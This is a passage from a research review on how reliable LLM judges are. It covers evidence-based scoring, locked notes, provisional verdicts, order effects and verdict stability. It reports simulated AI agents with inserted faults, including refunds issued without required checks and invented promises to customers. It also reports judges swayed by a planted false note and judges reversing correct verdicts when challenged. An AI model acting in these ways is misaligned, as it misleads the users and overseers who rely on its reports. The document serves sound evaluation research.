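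Labels are also a problem for bigger judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges, including GPT-4o, tended to favor answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and a person's over an LLM's. The judges rarely mentioned the label in their written reasons, so a developer who reads only the record may not notice the bias.

### Checking the quotations

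Quotations have a practical advantage over other notes because ordinary code can check whether the quoted words appear in the source. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built this check into RULERS, a system that turns a human rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages as evidence. Code checks the citations where it can. A statistical model trained on 200 human-scored texts then converts the results to the human scale.

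On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores was 0.71 with RULERS and 0.44 when it scored the essays directly, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Only the RULERS scores were statistically adjusted, so the evidence accounts for less than the full difference. Hong and colleagues report that the adjustment alone doesn't explain the gains.

They also tested AutoScore, an existing method that extracts the parts of a text relevant to the rubric before scoring it. Extracting this evidence first improved agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. On essays, AutoScore raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement from 0.20 to 0.35 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.44 to 0.39. On summaries, it raised GPT-4o's from 0.17 to 0.34 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.33 to 0.07.

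A citation check can detect invented quotations, but it doesn't establish whether a real quotation justifies the score. It also can't detect evidence that the judge left out.

### Listing the evidence on both sides

Even accurate evidence may not determine the verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database to check whether an AI agent had moved its contents correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But it had also seen a false note, supposedly from an expert pre-screening, and it failed the agent with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

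*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied a related failure in fact-checking. The judge reads a claim with evidence that human annotators collected, then calls the claim supported, refuted, conflicting (for mixed evidence) or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three judges nevertheless returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

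To see whether a written record would help, Xu split the task into two fresh calls:

1. One call lists the evidence that supports the claim and the evidence that refutes it. It has no verdict options.
2. Another call receives the claim, the original evidence and the list, and gives a verdict under the same instructions as the one-call judge.

The final call receives the same input as the one-call judge, plus the list, so this comparison is a cleaner test of the record than the one behind Proof-Before-Preference. Xu used 150 claims that the dataset labels as mixed and 100 with evidence on one side only. The table gives the error rates in percent. The last column gives the percentage of the remaining one-sided verdicts for which the judge's own list included evidence against the verdict.

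| Judge | One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, one call | One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, with list | "Conflicting" on one-sided evidence, one call | "Conflicting" on one-sided evidence, with list | Remaining one-sided verdicts with opposing evidence in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2 | 22.1 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3 | 38.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 47 |
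| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 35 |

One-sided verdicts fell by between a fifth and two fifths for three judges, and the 95% intervals for these reductions exclude zero. Mistral Small 4 showed no improvement.

With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 24 of its 44 one-sided verdicts on mixed claims but gave new one-sided verdicts on seven others, so the total fell to 27. Xu describes the effect as halving the failure, but that counts only the corrected verdicts.

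With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly called one-sided evidence conflicting on 20 of the 100 claims, up from 9. The list removed 17 errors of the opposite kind but added these 11, so the judge had mostly become readier to answer "conflicting". The same problem occurs with ties, but here the one-sided claims make it visible. The result for gpt-oss-120b is more convincing because the model made 14 fewer one-sided errors without giving more false "conflicting" verdicts.

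The last column separates two kinds of error. In about two thirds of the remaining errors by GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the judge had listed evidence against its verdict, typically two items, but overrode it. In the other third, the judge had listed no opposing evidence, so it had missed or misread that evidence. A better record could fix only the second kind of error.

These figures depend on the dataset's labels, which are hard to verify. When two people independently reviewed 20 claims, there was no claim that both considered conflicting. Results for open models can also depend on which provider hosts them. When gpt-oss-120b was run on another provider, its verdicts changed on 22% of claims. Its rate of one-sided verdicts on mixed claims differed by 9.5 points, about as much as it changed when the list was used.

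Clearer instructions had a larger effect than the list. Xu's standard prompt explains in detail when evidence is conflicting and gives three examples, without requiring an extra call. Compared with a prompt that only names and briefly defines the four verdicts, it prevented 51 one-sided verdicts by GPT-5.6 Terra on the 150 mixed claims and reduced false "conflicting" verdicts by nine.

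## When the record replaces the original answers

In Xu's two-call protocol, the final call received the original evidence together with the judge's list. A system can instead store the record and pass only that to the final call. This makes the verdict easier to audit, because a reviewer can read everything the final call received. But the final call cannot recover anything the record leaves out.

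### Four protocols on the same pairs

In August 2026, Singh measured the harm this does, using 500 pairs from each of three human preference datasets. HelpSteer3 supplied pairs of replies to the same conversation. For FeedbackQA, Singh paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated passages for each question. CoVal supplied one pair per prompt for which a strict majority of raters preferred the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with extended reasoning on, judged all 1,500 pairs under four protocols and in both answer orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

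Standard and structured judging let the judge see the answers when it decides. Evidence lock and pointwise lock make it decide from stored notes, written about both answers together (evidence lock) or about each one alone (pointwise lock). Under both locked protocols, the judge sees neither the task nor the answers in the final call, only what the notes mention of them.

The table gives agreement and order inconsistency in percent. Calls and tokens are per verdict in one answer order, and the token counts are for Claude.

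| Protocol | What the final call reads | Calls | Tokens written | Agreement, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 | Order inconsistency, Claude | Order inconsistency, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Task and both answers | 1 | 1,279 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Structured | Task and both answers | 1 | 1,864 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Evidence lock | Stored notes only | 2 | 4,183 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
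| Pointwise lock | Two stored assessments only | 3 | 6,825 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 18.6 | 12.7 |

The inconsistency figures for structured judging and pointwise lock come from adding Singh's reported differences to the standard figures, so they may be off by a tenth of a point.

Evidence lock did worse than structured judging, which also asks for criteria and evidence. Its agreement was 4.3 points lower for Claude and 5.6 points lower for GPT-5, and its order inconsistency was 9.5 and 8.0 points higher. The 95% intervals for all four differences exclude zero. Evidence lock also did worse than standard judging for both judges on all three datasets, by 2.4 to 7.2 points.

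Structured judging was harmless but didn't clearly help. Compared with standard judging, it lowered order inconsistency by 1.5 points for Claude and 0.5 for GPT-5, but both intervals include zero. Claude's interval runs from a drop of 3.3 points to a rise of 0.3, so a modest benefit is still possible. The changes in agreement, +0.7 points for Claude and −0.2 for GPT-5, are just as uncertain. Claude also wrote 46% more tokens with structured judging. Both models reason at length before they reply, so the request for evidence may mostly have made them write out work they had already done.

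### Why a record can lose the answer

Information theory gives a reason to expect some loss. Let Y be the correct verdict, X the source, and R a record that a model writes from X alone. Then

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I(Y; X), the mutual information, measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the data-processing inequality. In plain words, rewriting a text can remove information about the right verdict but can't add any. The two sides are equal only if the record keeps everything in the source that bears on the verdict. When the final call sees both the source and the record, it has I(Y; X, R) = I(Y; X), so the notes still add no information, though they may help the judge use what is there.

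The inequality limits the best possible judge. A real judge may overlook things in a long source and do better with good notes, so a locked record doesn't have to lower agreement. The inequality doesn't apply if the call that writes the record adds outside information, for instance by searching the web.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a case where the record lost all evidence of some faults. Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs of an AI agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged, word for word. A judge with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because its input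 was the same. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

A developer can test a record the same way, by choosing two sources that differ in one respect that matters, having the judge write a record of each, and checking whether the records differ in that respect. If they don't, a final call based only on the records can't detect the difference, however capable the model is.

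### How much do the notes lose?

A simple model turns Singh's figures into an estimate. Suppose that Claude is right 76% of the time when the notes keep the deciding difference between the answers, as in structured judging, and 50% of the time when they don't. If k is the share of records that keep it,

0.76k + 0.50(1 − k) = 0.717,

so k is about 0.83. Roughly one record in six would then have lost what mattered. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 78%.

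The 50% figure holds if a judge that doesn't see the deciding difference guesses between A and B. It may call a tie instead, which never matches a strict preference. If it always did so, the second term would be zero and k would be 0.717/0.76, or 94%. Judges often decline to pick a verdict when they lack evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that when fact-checking judges received evidence that belonged to other claims, a 9-billion-parameter judge reached a definite verdict on only 43 of 300 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. Under this model, the share of Claude's records that keep the difference is therefore probably between 83% and 94%.

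Singh also measured this more directly by having another model check whether Claude's explanations mentioned the criterion that had decided the human raters' judgments. They did so in 73.4% of cases under standard judging, 72.1% under structured judging, 65.2% under evidence lock and 62.1% under pointwise lock. About 89% as many explanations mentioned the criterion under evidence lock as under standard judging, which is within the range above. This is only a rough check, since a model assigned the labels and Singh treats them as exploratory. The rate of unsupported claims hardly changed, from 2.0% to 1.9%, which suggests that the problem was omission rather than invention.

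Lack of space probably didn't cause the losses. The median pair of answers has 3,128 characters in HelpSteer3 and 1,042 in CoVal, yet both judges lost least on HelpSteer3. A typical CoVal pair has fewer than 200 words, so the notes could have quoted both answers in full. It seems hard to pick out what will matter before comparing the answers.

### How order gets into the notes

Under evidence lock, the judge writes new notes for each answer order, so the order can affect the notes as well as the final call. With A first, the judge may describe A in detail and then describe B mainly by how it differs from A. In the final call, the judge can't check whether that description is fair, and the order of the notes may also sway its verdict.

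Pointwise lock removes one of them, because the judge assesses each answer without seeing the other. Order inconsistency was still 18.6% for Claude and 12.7% for GPT-5, well above the rates under standard judging. Writing the notes separately evidently doesn't stop answer order from affecting the comparison that follows.

Some of the increase may be noise. Neither model lets users turn off random sampling while it reasons, and Singh ran each protocol only once per order, so the second set of notes may have differed in emphasis by chance. A protocol with more calls has more opportunities for such differences. Zarei and colleagues avoided part of the problem by reusing the same analyses in both orders.

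### What Singh's experiment cannot separate

Evidence lock adds a call, freezes the notes and removes the source all at once, and Singh acknowledges that the experiment can't show which of these changes causes the harm. The missing source is the most likely cause, but this is an inference from the data-processing argument.

Ties also complicate the comparison, because every label in the three datasets is a strict preference and a tie always counts as an error. Singh doesn't report how often the judges called ties. If ties replaced verdicts that would have been right 60% of the time, six extra ties per 100 judgments would explain the whole 3.6-point gap between evidence lock and standard judging for Claude, and about ten would explain GPT-5's 5.8-point gap. Calling a tie is a sensible response to notes that lack the deciding difference, even though it lowers the score.

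The next experiment should freeze the notes and let the final call see the source as well. If Claude's agreement returned to about 76%, the missing source would explain the drop. If it stayed near 72%, the frozen notes would be misleading the judge even with the answers in view. A further condition with two calls and no notes would show whether the extra call matters. Proof-Before-Preference comes close to this experiment, since its template leaves the summaries in view, but Tapwal and colleagues didn't test a version without them.

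*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studies a different task, but researchers could adapt its design. Judges had to spot answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. They saw the old and new versions of the clause, either alone or with a status line from a record of which clauses had been replaced. The researchers also damaged the record, for instance by deleting a quarter or half of its links, and showed judges the resulting status line with the same two texts. Comparing these judgments with those based on the texts alone shows whether gaps in a record can mislead a judge that still sees the source. A test of a commit-then-judge protocol would need the judge to write the record itself.

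A judge may fail to check the source even when it has access to it. Mohammadi's step-checking judge was shown everything the agent had done, yet it flagged only 9 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise, such as one to cancel a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The judge's instructions also affected its results. When it was shown every step but told to report only problems with the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69 for faults that left the reply unchanged.

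A judge can also have the right information and still give a verdict that contradicts it. Many of the one-sided verdicts in Xu's test (see the previous section) went against evidence the judge had listed. When Xu asked the judges about these claims in a fresh call, without a list, they recognized the evidence as two-sided about as often as their lists had shown it to be. A fuller record wouldn't have prevented the verdicts that contradicted the listed evidence.

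### Judging from summaries

The clearest case in which summaries did little harm comes from search engines. Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B rate the relevance of documents to search queries from 0 to 3 in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025). The judges read either the full document or a summary of about 80 or 120 tokens that GPT-4o had written without seeing the query.

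The table shows agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Collection | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, 80-token summary | Llama-3.1-8B, full text | Llama-3.1-8B, 80-token summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.582 | 0.583 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.277 | 0.245 |
| Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2024 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.198 | 0.165 |

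GPT-4o did as well with summaries as with full texts on all three collections, while Llama did worse with summaries on two of them. The first two collections are a weak test because their texts are so short that summarizing barely shortened them. GPT-4o's result is more convincing on the third, where documents average 363 tokens.

The summaries lost detail that affected even GPT-4o's ratings. On the third collection, it rated 21.1% of documents irrelevant from the full text and 26.1% from the 80-token summaries. The share it rated marginally relevant fell from 57.1% to 52.4%, presumably because the summaries omitted passing mentions of the topic. People rated 37.3% of documents irrelevant, so GPT-4o was too generous with the full text, and the summaries brought its figure closer to theirs.

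These results are compatible with Singh's. A summary is likely to keep a document's main subject, which usually determines relevance, but it may omit the one sentence that decides between two good answers. Mohtadi and colleagues' judges also had the query, while Singh's final call received only notes. People seem to cope with summaries too. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), workers who read summarized evidence were about as accurate as those who read it in full, and completed nearly twice as many judgments in the same time.

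Research papers come with a ready-made summary, the abstract. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) had three models score 58 journal articles 30 times each, from the abstract or the full text. The sample was too small to establish which input produced scores that agreed better with expert ratings, but each model's average score was lowest with abstracts.

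The written reviews suggest why. ChatGPT didn't account for having only an abstract. In one case it asked for more detail on the sample size, the participants and the coding of the data, all of which the full article provided. A locked record could cause the same error if the final call treats something missing from the notes as missing from the answer. Pointwise lock seems especially prone to this error because the judge may mention a feature in one assessment and omit it from the other, even though both answers have it.

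*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that switching from abstracts to full text changed which kinds of health and life science article scored well. Scores generally rose, though earlier studies had found no matching gain in accuracy. One explanation it offers is that models treat long, complex descriptions of methods as a sign of quality. A cruder way to shorten a paper than using its abstract is to cut it off after a set number of pages. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini compare 1,000 conference submissions in pairs, using at most the first ten pages of each. They used the resulting ranking to predict which 30% of the papers would fall nearest the acceptance line. Of the papers they picked, 41% were in the band implied by the human scores and decisions,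 compared with 30% expected by chance. The shortened papers therefore contained some useful information, but this result doesn't show how much the missing pages mattered.

### Finding what a record leaves out

Having another judge compare a record with its source may not reveal what the record leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that judges are poor at spotting omissions. They studied notes of medical consultations, which are records made from transcripts. Even notes written by clinicians leave out a lot. In one public collection, all 53 notes that the researchers checked had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, and missing facts made up 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies of any severity.

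In their main test, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and had judges score both against the transcript. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't produce usable detection.

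Turning the search for gaps into a series of checks helped. The judge first lists the facts established in the transcript, then decides whether the note contains each one. With separate calls, the judge flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. When it did the same work in one call, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both versions missed most omissions, and both failed when the note repeated the missing fact somewhere else.

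The list is itself a record, and it helps here because the judge uses it to examine the source and the note. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest came from giving a separate yes-or-no verdict on each fact.

Checking a record's format won't reveal a gap either. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), researchers degraded the evidence passing through a pipeline of several model calls. The share of correctly formatted records rose, but the stages that depended on the evidence did worse.

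### What the extra calls cost

Claude wrote 3.3 times as many tokens under evidence lock as under standard judging, and 5.3 times as many under pointwise lock. Two standard verdicts, one in each answer order, take about 2,560 tokens, and a single evidence-lock verdict takes 4,183, so a developer who has enough tokens for evidence lock can instead judge every pair in both orders.

Elaborate pipelines do no better at judging AI agents that operate phones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared judges on 931 recorded runs that people had labeled as successes or failures. With GPT-5-mini, a single call that read the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots was right 90.8% of the time and used about 3,500 tokens per run. A three-stage judge was right 87.6% of the time and used 70,700 tokens. It extracted key points from the task, scored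 every screenshot for relevance, and decided from the ones it kept.

One judge in the same study worked from the last screenshot, a list of the elements on the screen and a summary of the agent's steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 87.2%, slightly above the 86.0% of the judge that saw up to 48 screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, it reached 82.8%, eight points below the judge that saw the screenshots. Whether a summary is good enough can therefore depend on the model used as the judge.

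Using the extra calls for repeated verdicts may not help either. When Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the step-checking judge, the time per run rose from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds with no measurable gain. The majority missed 42 of the invented promises, and on 32 of those none of the three verdicts had flagged a fault, so voting could not have corrected the error.

Shortening the source can save money if the method protects the parts most likely to matter. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, use fixed rules to mark each step of an agent's run as normal, a warning or an error. If step i produced ℓᵢ characters of output, the system tries to keep at least

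mᵢ = min(ℓᵢ, M)

of them, where M is smallest for normal steps and largest for errors. It removes repeated text and trims the longest normal outputs first, until the run fits into 50,000 characters. One call then judges the shortened run.

They compared this with AgentRx, an existing method that makes several calls per run, using GPT-5-mini for both. On one set of failed runs, among those where each method reported a problem, the single call located the failure within three steps of where people had marked it 83% of the time, compared with 45% for AgentRx. Judging all 73 runs in the study cost $0.42 with the single call and $2.46 with AgentRx. The methods differ in more than input length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortening. The rules also give extra space only to the steps they mark. Used without a judge, they found a problem in 57% of the failed runs in one set and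 31% in the other, so many failed runs had no step marked for extra space.

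## When an early judgment steers the final one

A record that preserves every relevant fact can still do harm if it also contains an opinion about the outcome. An LLM judge that writes "The second summary gives the wrong date" is noting evidence, but if it writes "The first summary looks better so far", it is recording a provisional verdict, a judgment made before it has read or weighed all the material.

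A provisional verdict can bias the final one in two ways. The judge may give more weight to later evidence that fits its first view. It may also try to stay consistent with what it has already written. The first effect is familiar from research on people. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2001 experiment in which mock jurors who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted the same evidence in ways that supported it.

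Neither effect has a rational basis. Suppose a judge reads evidence e₁, states a provisional verdict v, and then reads evidence e₂. The judge based v on e₁ alone, so v can't contain any information about guilt that e₁ lacks, and

P(guilty | e₁, v, e₂) = P(guilty | e₁, e₂).

The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either, so P(guilty | e₁, e₂) = P(guilty | e₂, e₁). Two experiments, one on people and one on language models, tested both equations using the same criminal cases.

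### Rating guilt halfway through a case

Wojciechowski and colleagues recruited 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defense attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Each participant read summaries of six real criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) after reading both parts. For three of the six cases, they also rated it after the first part.

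In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 English translations of the cases. Each model completed 720 trials, each in a new session with a randomly chosen case, order and rating procedure. The models had to reply with only a number, so the halfway rating was a provisional verdict without notes or reasons.

The table shows the average final ratings. The last two columns give the order effect, meaning how much higher the rating was when the incriminating part came last.

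| Who rated | Incriminating part first, one rating | Incriminating part first, halfway rating too | Exonerating part first, one rating | Exonerating part first, halfway rating too | Order effect, one rating | Order effect, halfway rating too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

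People and both models gave more weight to whatever they read last, and the halfway rating made this worse for all three. It roughly doubled the order effect for people and raised it by almost half for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 was much steadier, but its order effect also grew. Some cases came up more often than others by chance, which makes small differences between these averages unreliable. After adjusting for the case, the researchers still found that the halfway rating and the order of evidence interacted in both models.

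The halfway rating affected people and models differently. People's final ratings became more extreme in the direction of the last evidence, which Wojciechowski and colleagues call the Evaluation Bias. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating part came first and 1.27 when it came last. GPT-5.2's ratings rose mainly when the incriminating part came last.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have anchored on their own earlier answer, but this can't be the whole explanation. Anchoring would explain why GPT-4o rated guilt higher after first rating the incriminating part. But a model that first rated only the exonerating part should have started from a low number, which should have pulled its final rating down. Instead, the final rating rose most in this case. People also moved away from their first rating in both orders.

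The extra reply could have changed the result, whatever the question was. Bessis and colleagues propose a control in which the model answers a neutral question halfway through, but they didn't run it. Having the model take neutral notes on the first part, without rating guilt, would be even more useful because it would allow a direct comparison between taking notes and giving a provisional verdict.

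The human evidence has limits too. Participants read the cases at home, so the researchers couldn't check that they followed the instructions. In a supervised follow-up with psychology students, both effects appeared the first time the students saw the cases, but only the order effect appeared when they judged them again three weeks later. Provisional judgments can also entrench a first impression. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people who judged guilt more often along the way were less likely to change their initial view. How provisional judgments affect people evidently depends on the task.

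### Instructions and delay

Bessis and colleagues tried three changes to the instructions. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to reason carefully and take its time, and a third to be prepared to justify its rating with details from the case.

For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced the order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth. The other two instructions made no reliable difference, and none of the three stopped the halfway rating from inflating the final one. For GPT-5.2, asking the model to be ready to justify its rating nearly doubled the order effect, adding 0.39 points. The legal-expert and justification prompts also made the halfway rating more influential. The models never wrote out a justification, so these results aren't evidence against writing reasons before a verdict. They do suggest that a general appeal to care or fairness is a poor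 safeguard.

Leaving out the halfway rating worked better for GPT-5.2 than any of these instructions, though it didn't eliminate the order effect in either model. In an experiment on legal judgments with 159 people, Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect when participants gave a single judgment at the end, but a recency effect when they judged step by step.

### Answering too soon in long conversations

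A judge that reads a long document in parts, or follows an AI agent's work step by step, has many opportunities to commit to a judgment early. The closest large body of evidence comes from ordinary conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but the user reveals only in the final piece that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "3 hours" before that piece arrives has to change its answer to 5 hours to be correct.

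Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so breaking up the text was not the main problem.

Models scored lower in conversations where they answered early. On math and coding tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the exchange averaged 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when a model answered, so harder or vaguer tasks may account for part of this gap. But later answers also showed traces of earlier ones. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, which Laban and colleagues attribute to models building on old attempts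 they should have discarded.

They also tested whether repeating the whole task at the end would help. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the ordinary conversation and 76.6 when the user added a final message listing everything again. It scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it, so the remaining gap of 14 points comes from the earlier conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 18 points. The earlier conversation included the user's fragments as well as the model's replies, so premature answers may not account for the whole gap.

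Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated its tests on models from GPT-5 onward in early 2026 and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss in systems that look up documents before answering, although at least one model kept nearly all its performance.

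Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the effect of a model's own earlier replies on its final answer. They took finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", leaving the user's messages unchanged. Each model then wrote its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this corrected 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) to fail.

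Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model may answer differently on a second try. But in a check on 40 conversations with one small model, removing the old replies raised the average score by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with just generating the last answer again. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so the typical benefit is smaller, averaging only 0.03 across all tasks and models. Removing the replies improved results on tasks that involved choosing software commands but worsened them on coding, where earlier replies presumably contained useful work.

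They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of these conversations, removing at least one reply improved the result. But most individual replies made no difference and about a tenth were helpful, so removing all the earlier replies is a crude remedy. None of these tasks involved judging, but the results support the same distinction as the criminal cases, between earlier work that a model can use and an earlier conclusion that it may struggle to abandon.

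### A planted error that rarely reached the ruling

An early error doesn't always steer the final decision. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models write rulings in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers altered one procedural fact in one lawyer's arguments, most often the lower court's decision. The models also had files containing the correct record.

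The models adopted the planted error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The true rate may be even lower, because when people checked 15 of the rulings that the automatic labeling had counted as adopting the error, a majority of them agreed with the label in only 5.

Most rulings that avoided the error didn't mention it. Without special instructions, the models explicitly corrected it in 9% of rulings. This rose to 25% when the prompt listed the judge's duties, including weighing arguments against the evidence in the record. Claude Opus 5 corrected the error most often, in 53% of rulings without the list and 84% with it. A reader of the other models' rulings would often be unable to tell whether the judge had noticed the error or just not mentioned the fact.

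These results are reassuring about mistakes a judge can check, but they don't show that judges resist their own provisional verdicts. The error came from a lawyer, and the models may have remembered the real cases from training. A judge could find it harder to abandon a wrong solution it worked out itself, as the next section discusses.

Another part of the same study, a simulation of peer review, is closer to a provisional verdict. One agent read a paper with its reviews and recommended whether to accept it. A second agent received the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. The researchers wrote three vague reviews that opposed the paper's real outcome and one detailed review that supported it.

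The second agent followed the recommendation in 933 of 944 decisions, and in 891 of 939 when prompted to decide independently and override recommendations based only on vote counts. Both agents read the same material and might have agreed anyway, and the study has no matched condition in which the second agent decides without seeing the recommendation. Still, a second review that almost never changes the result provides little protection. The contrast with the court cases makes sense, since a judge can look up what a lower court decided but can't determine from the record alone whether a paper deserves acceptance.

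### Giving up a verdict too easily

A judge can fail by sticking to its first verdict, but also by giving it up too easily when challenged. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers and then continued the conversation. None of the 200 verdicts changed when they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, but 49% changed when they challenged the verdict and favored the other answer.

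The challenges overturned 54% of verdicts that disagreed with human preferences, but also 45% of those that agreed. About 68% of the original verdicts agreed with people. Out of 100 verdicts, the challenges would therefore reverse

- 0.45 × 68 ≈ 31 that were right,
- 0.54 × 32 ≈ 17 that were wrong.

That makes about 64% of the reversals harmful, and agreement would fall from 68% to about 54%. The judges were only slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one.

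In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenge would favor without regard to the judge's verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the challenges didn't move them towards the favored answer any more than neutral reconsideration did. Both models are old, and stronger ones may be less affected by challenges.

The original verdicts had high confidence scores, between 70 and 100 out of 100, so a developer couldn't have used the scores to identify which verdicts were likely to be reversed. After a reversal, the new explanation shared little wording with the old one. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judges were justifying a new position and hadn't found a specific mistake in the earlier reasoning.

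A commitment is useful only if the judge keeps to it under pressure unrelated to quality and revises it when given evidence about quality. Locking the record protects it from such pressure but also prevents the judge from correcting omissions. If the judge can revise whenever someone objects, it may give way to objections that have no bearing on quality.

### Rules for a useful commitment

The evidence supports keeping provisional verdicts out of the record, including scores, rankings and remarks about which candidate is ahead. Singh's evidence lock, Proof-Before-Preference and Xu's lists of evidence all apply this rule, but none of those studies compared its protocol with an otherwise identical one that allowed a provisional winner. In the closest test, the criminal-case experiment, the provisional rating increased order effects in both models. Banning provisional verdicts doesn't guarantee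 neutrality, though. Notes that list five faults in one answer and none in the other already favor the other answer, whether or not those faults matter.

The criminal cases and Qiao and Lagnado's work on people more directly support delaying the verdict until the judge has read everything. If the judge reads a long text in parts, this means asking it only for notes after each part. The conversation experiments also suggest making the final decision in a fresh call that receives the complete source and the notes but not the earlier discussion. GPT-4o did much better with a complete list and no history than with the same list at the end of a conversation. None of these studies tested the fresh call with a judge's own notes.

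Corrections need a rule of their own. Dutta and Moharir propose that a judge should have to identify a substantive error before it changes its verdict, but they didn't test this. One way to implement it would be as follows:

1. The judge quotes the passage in the source that its earlier note got wrong or left out.
2. Code checks that the quoted words appear in the source.
3. The judge adds a corrected note next to the old one, so that a reviewer can see both.
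4. The final call decides from the source and the corrected notes.

An objection that doesn't point to anything in the source would then leave the judgment unchanged. This should also help the judge correct real mistakes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that models often struggle to correct themselves unprompted but can do so once they know where the error is. The first step is the weak point, because a judge under pressure could quote a genuine but irrelevant passage to justify a reversal.

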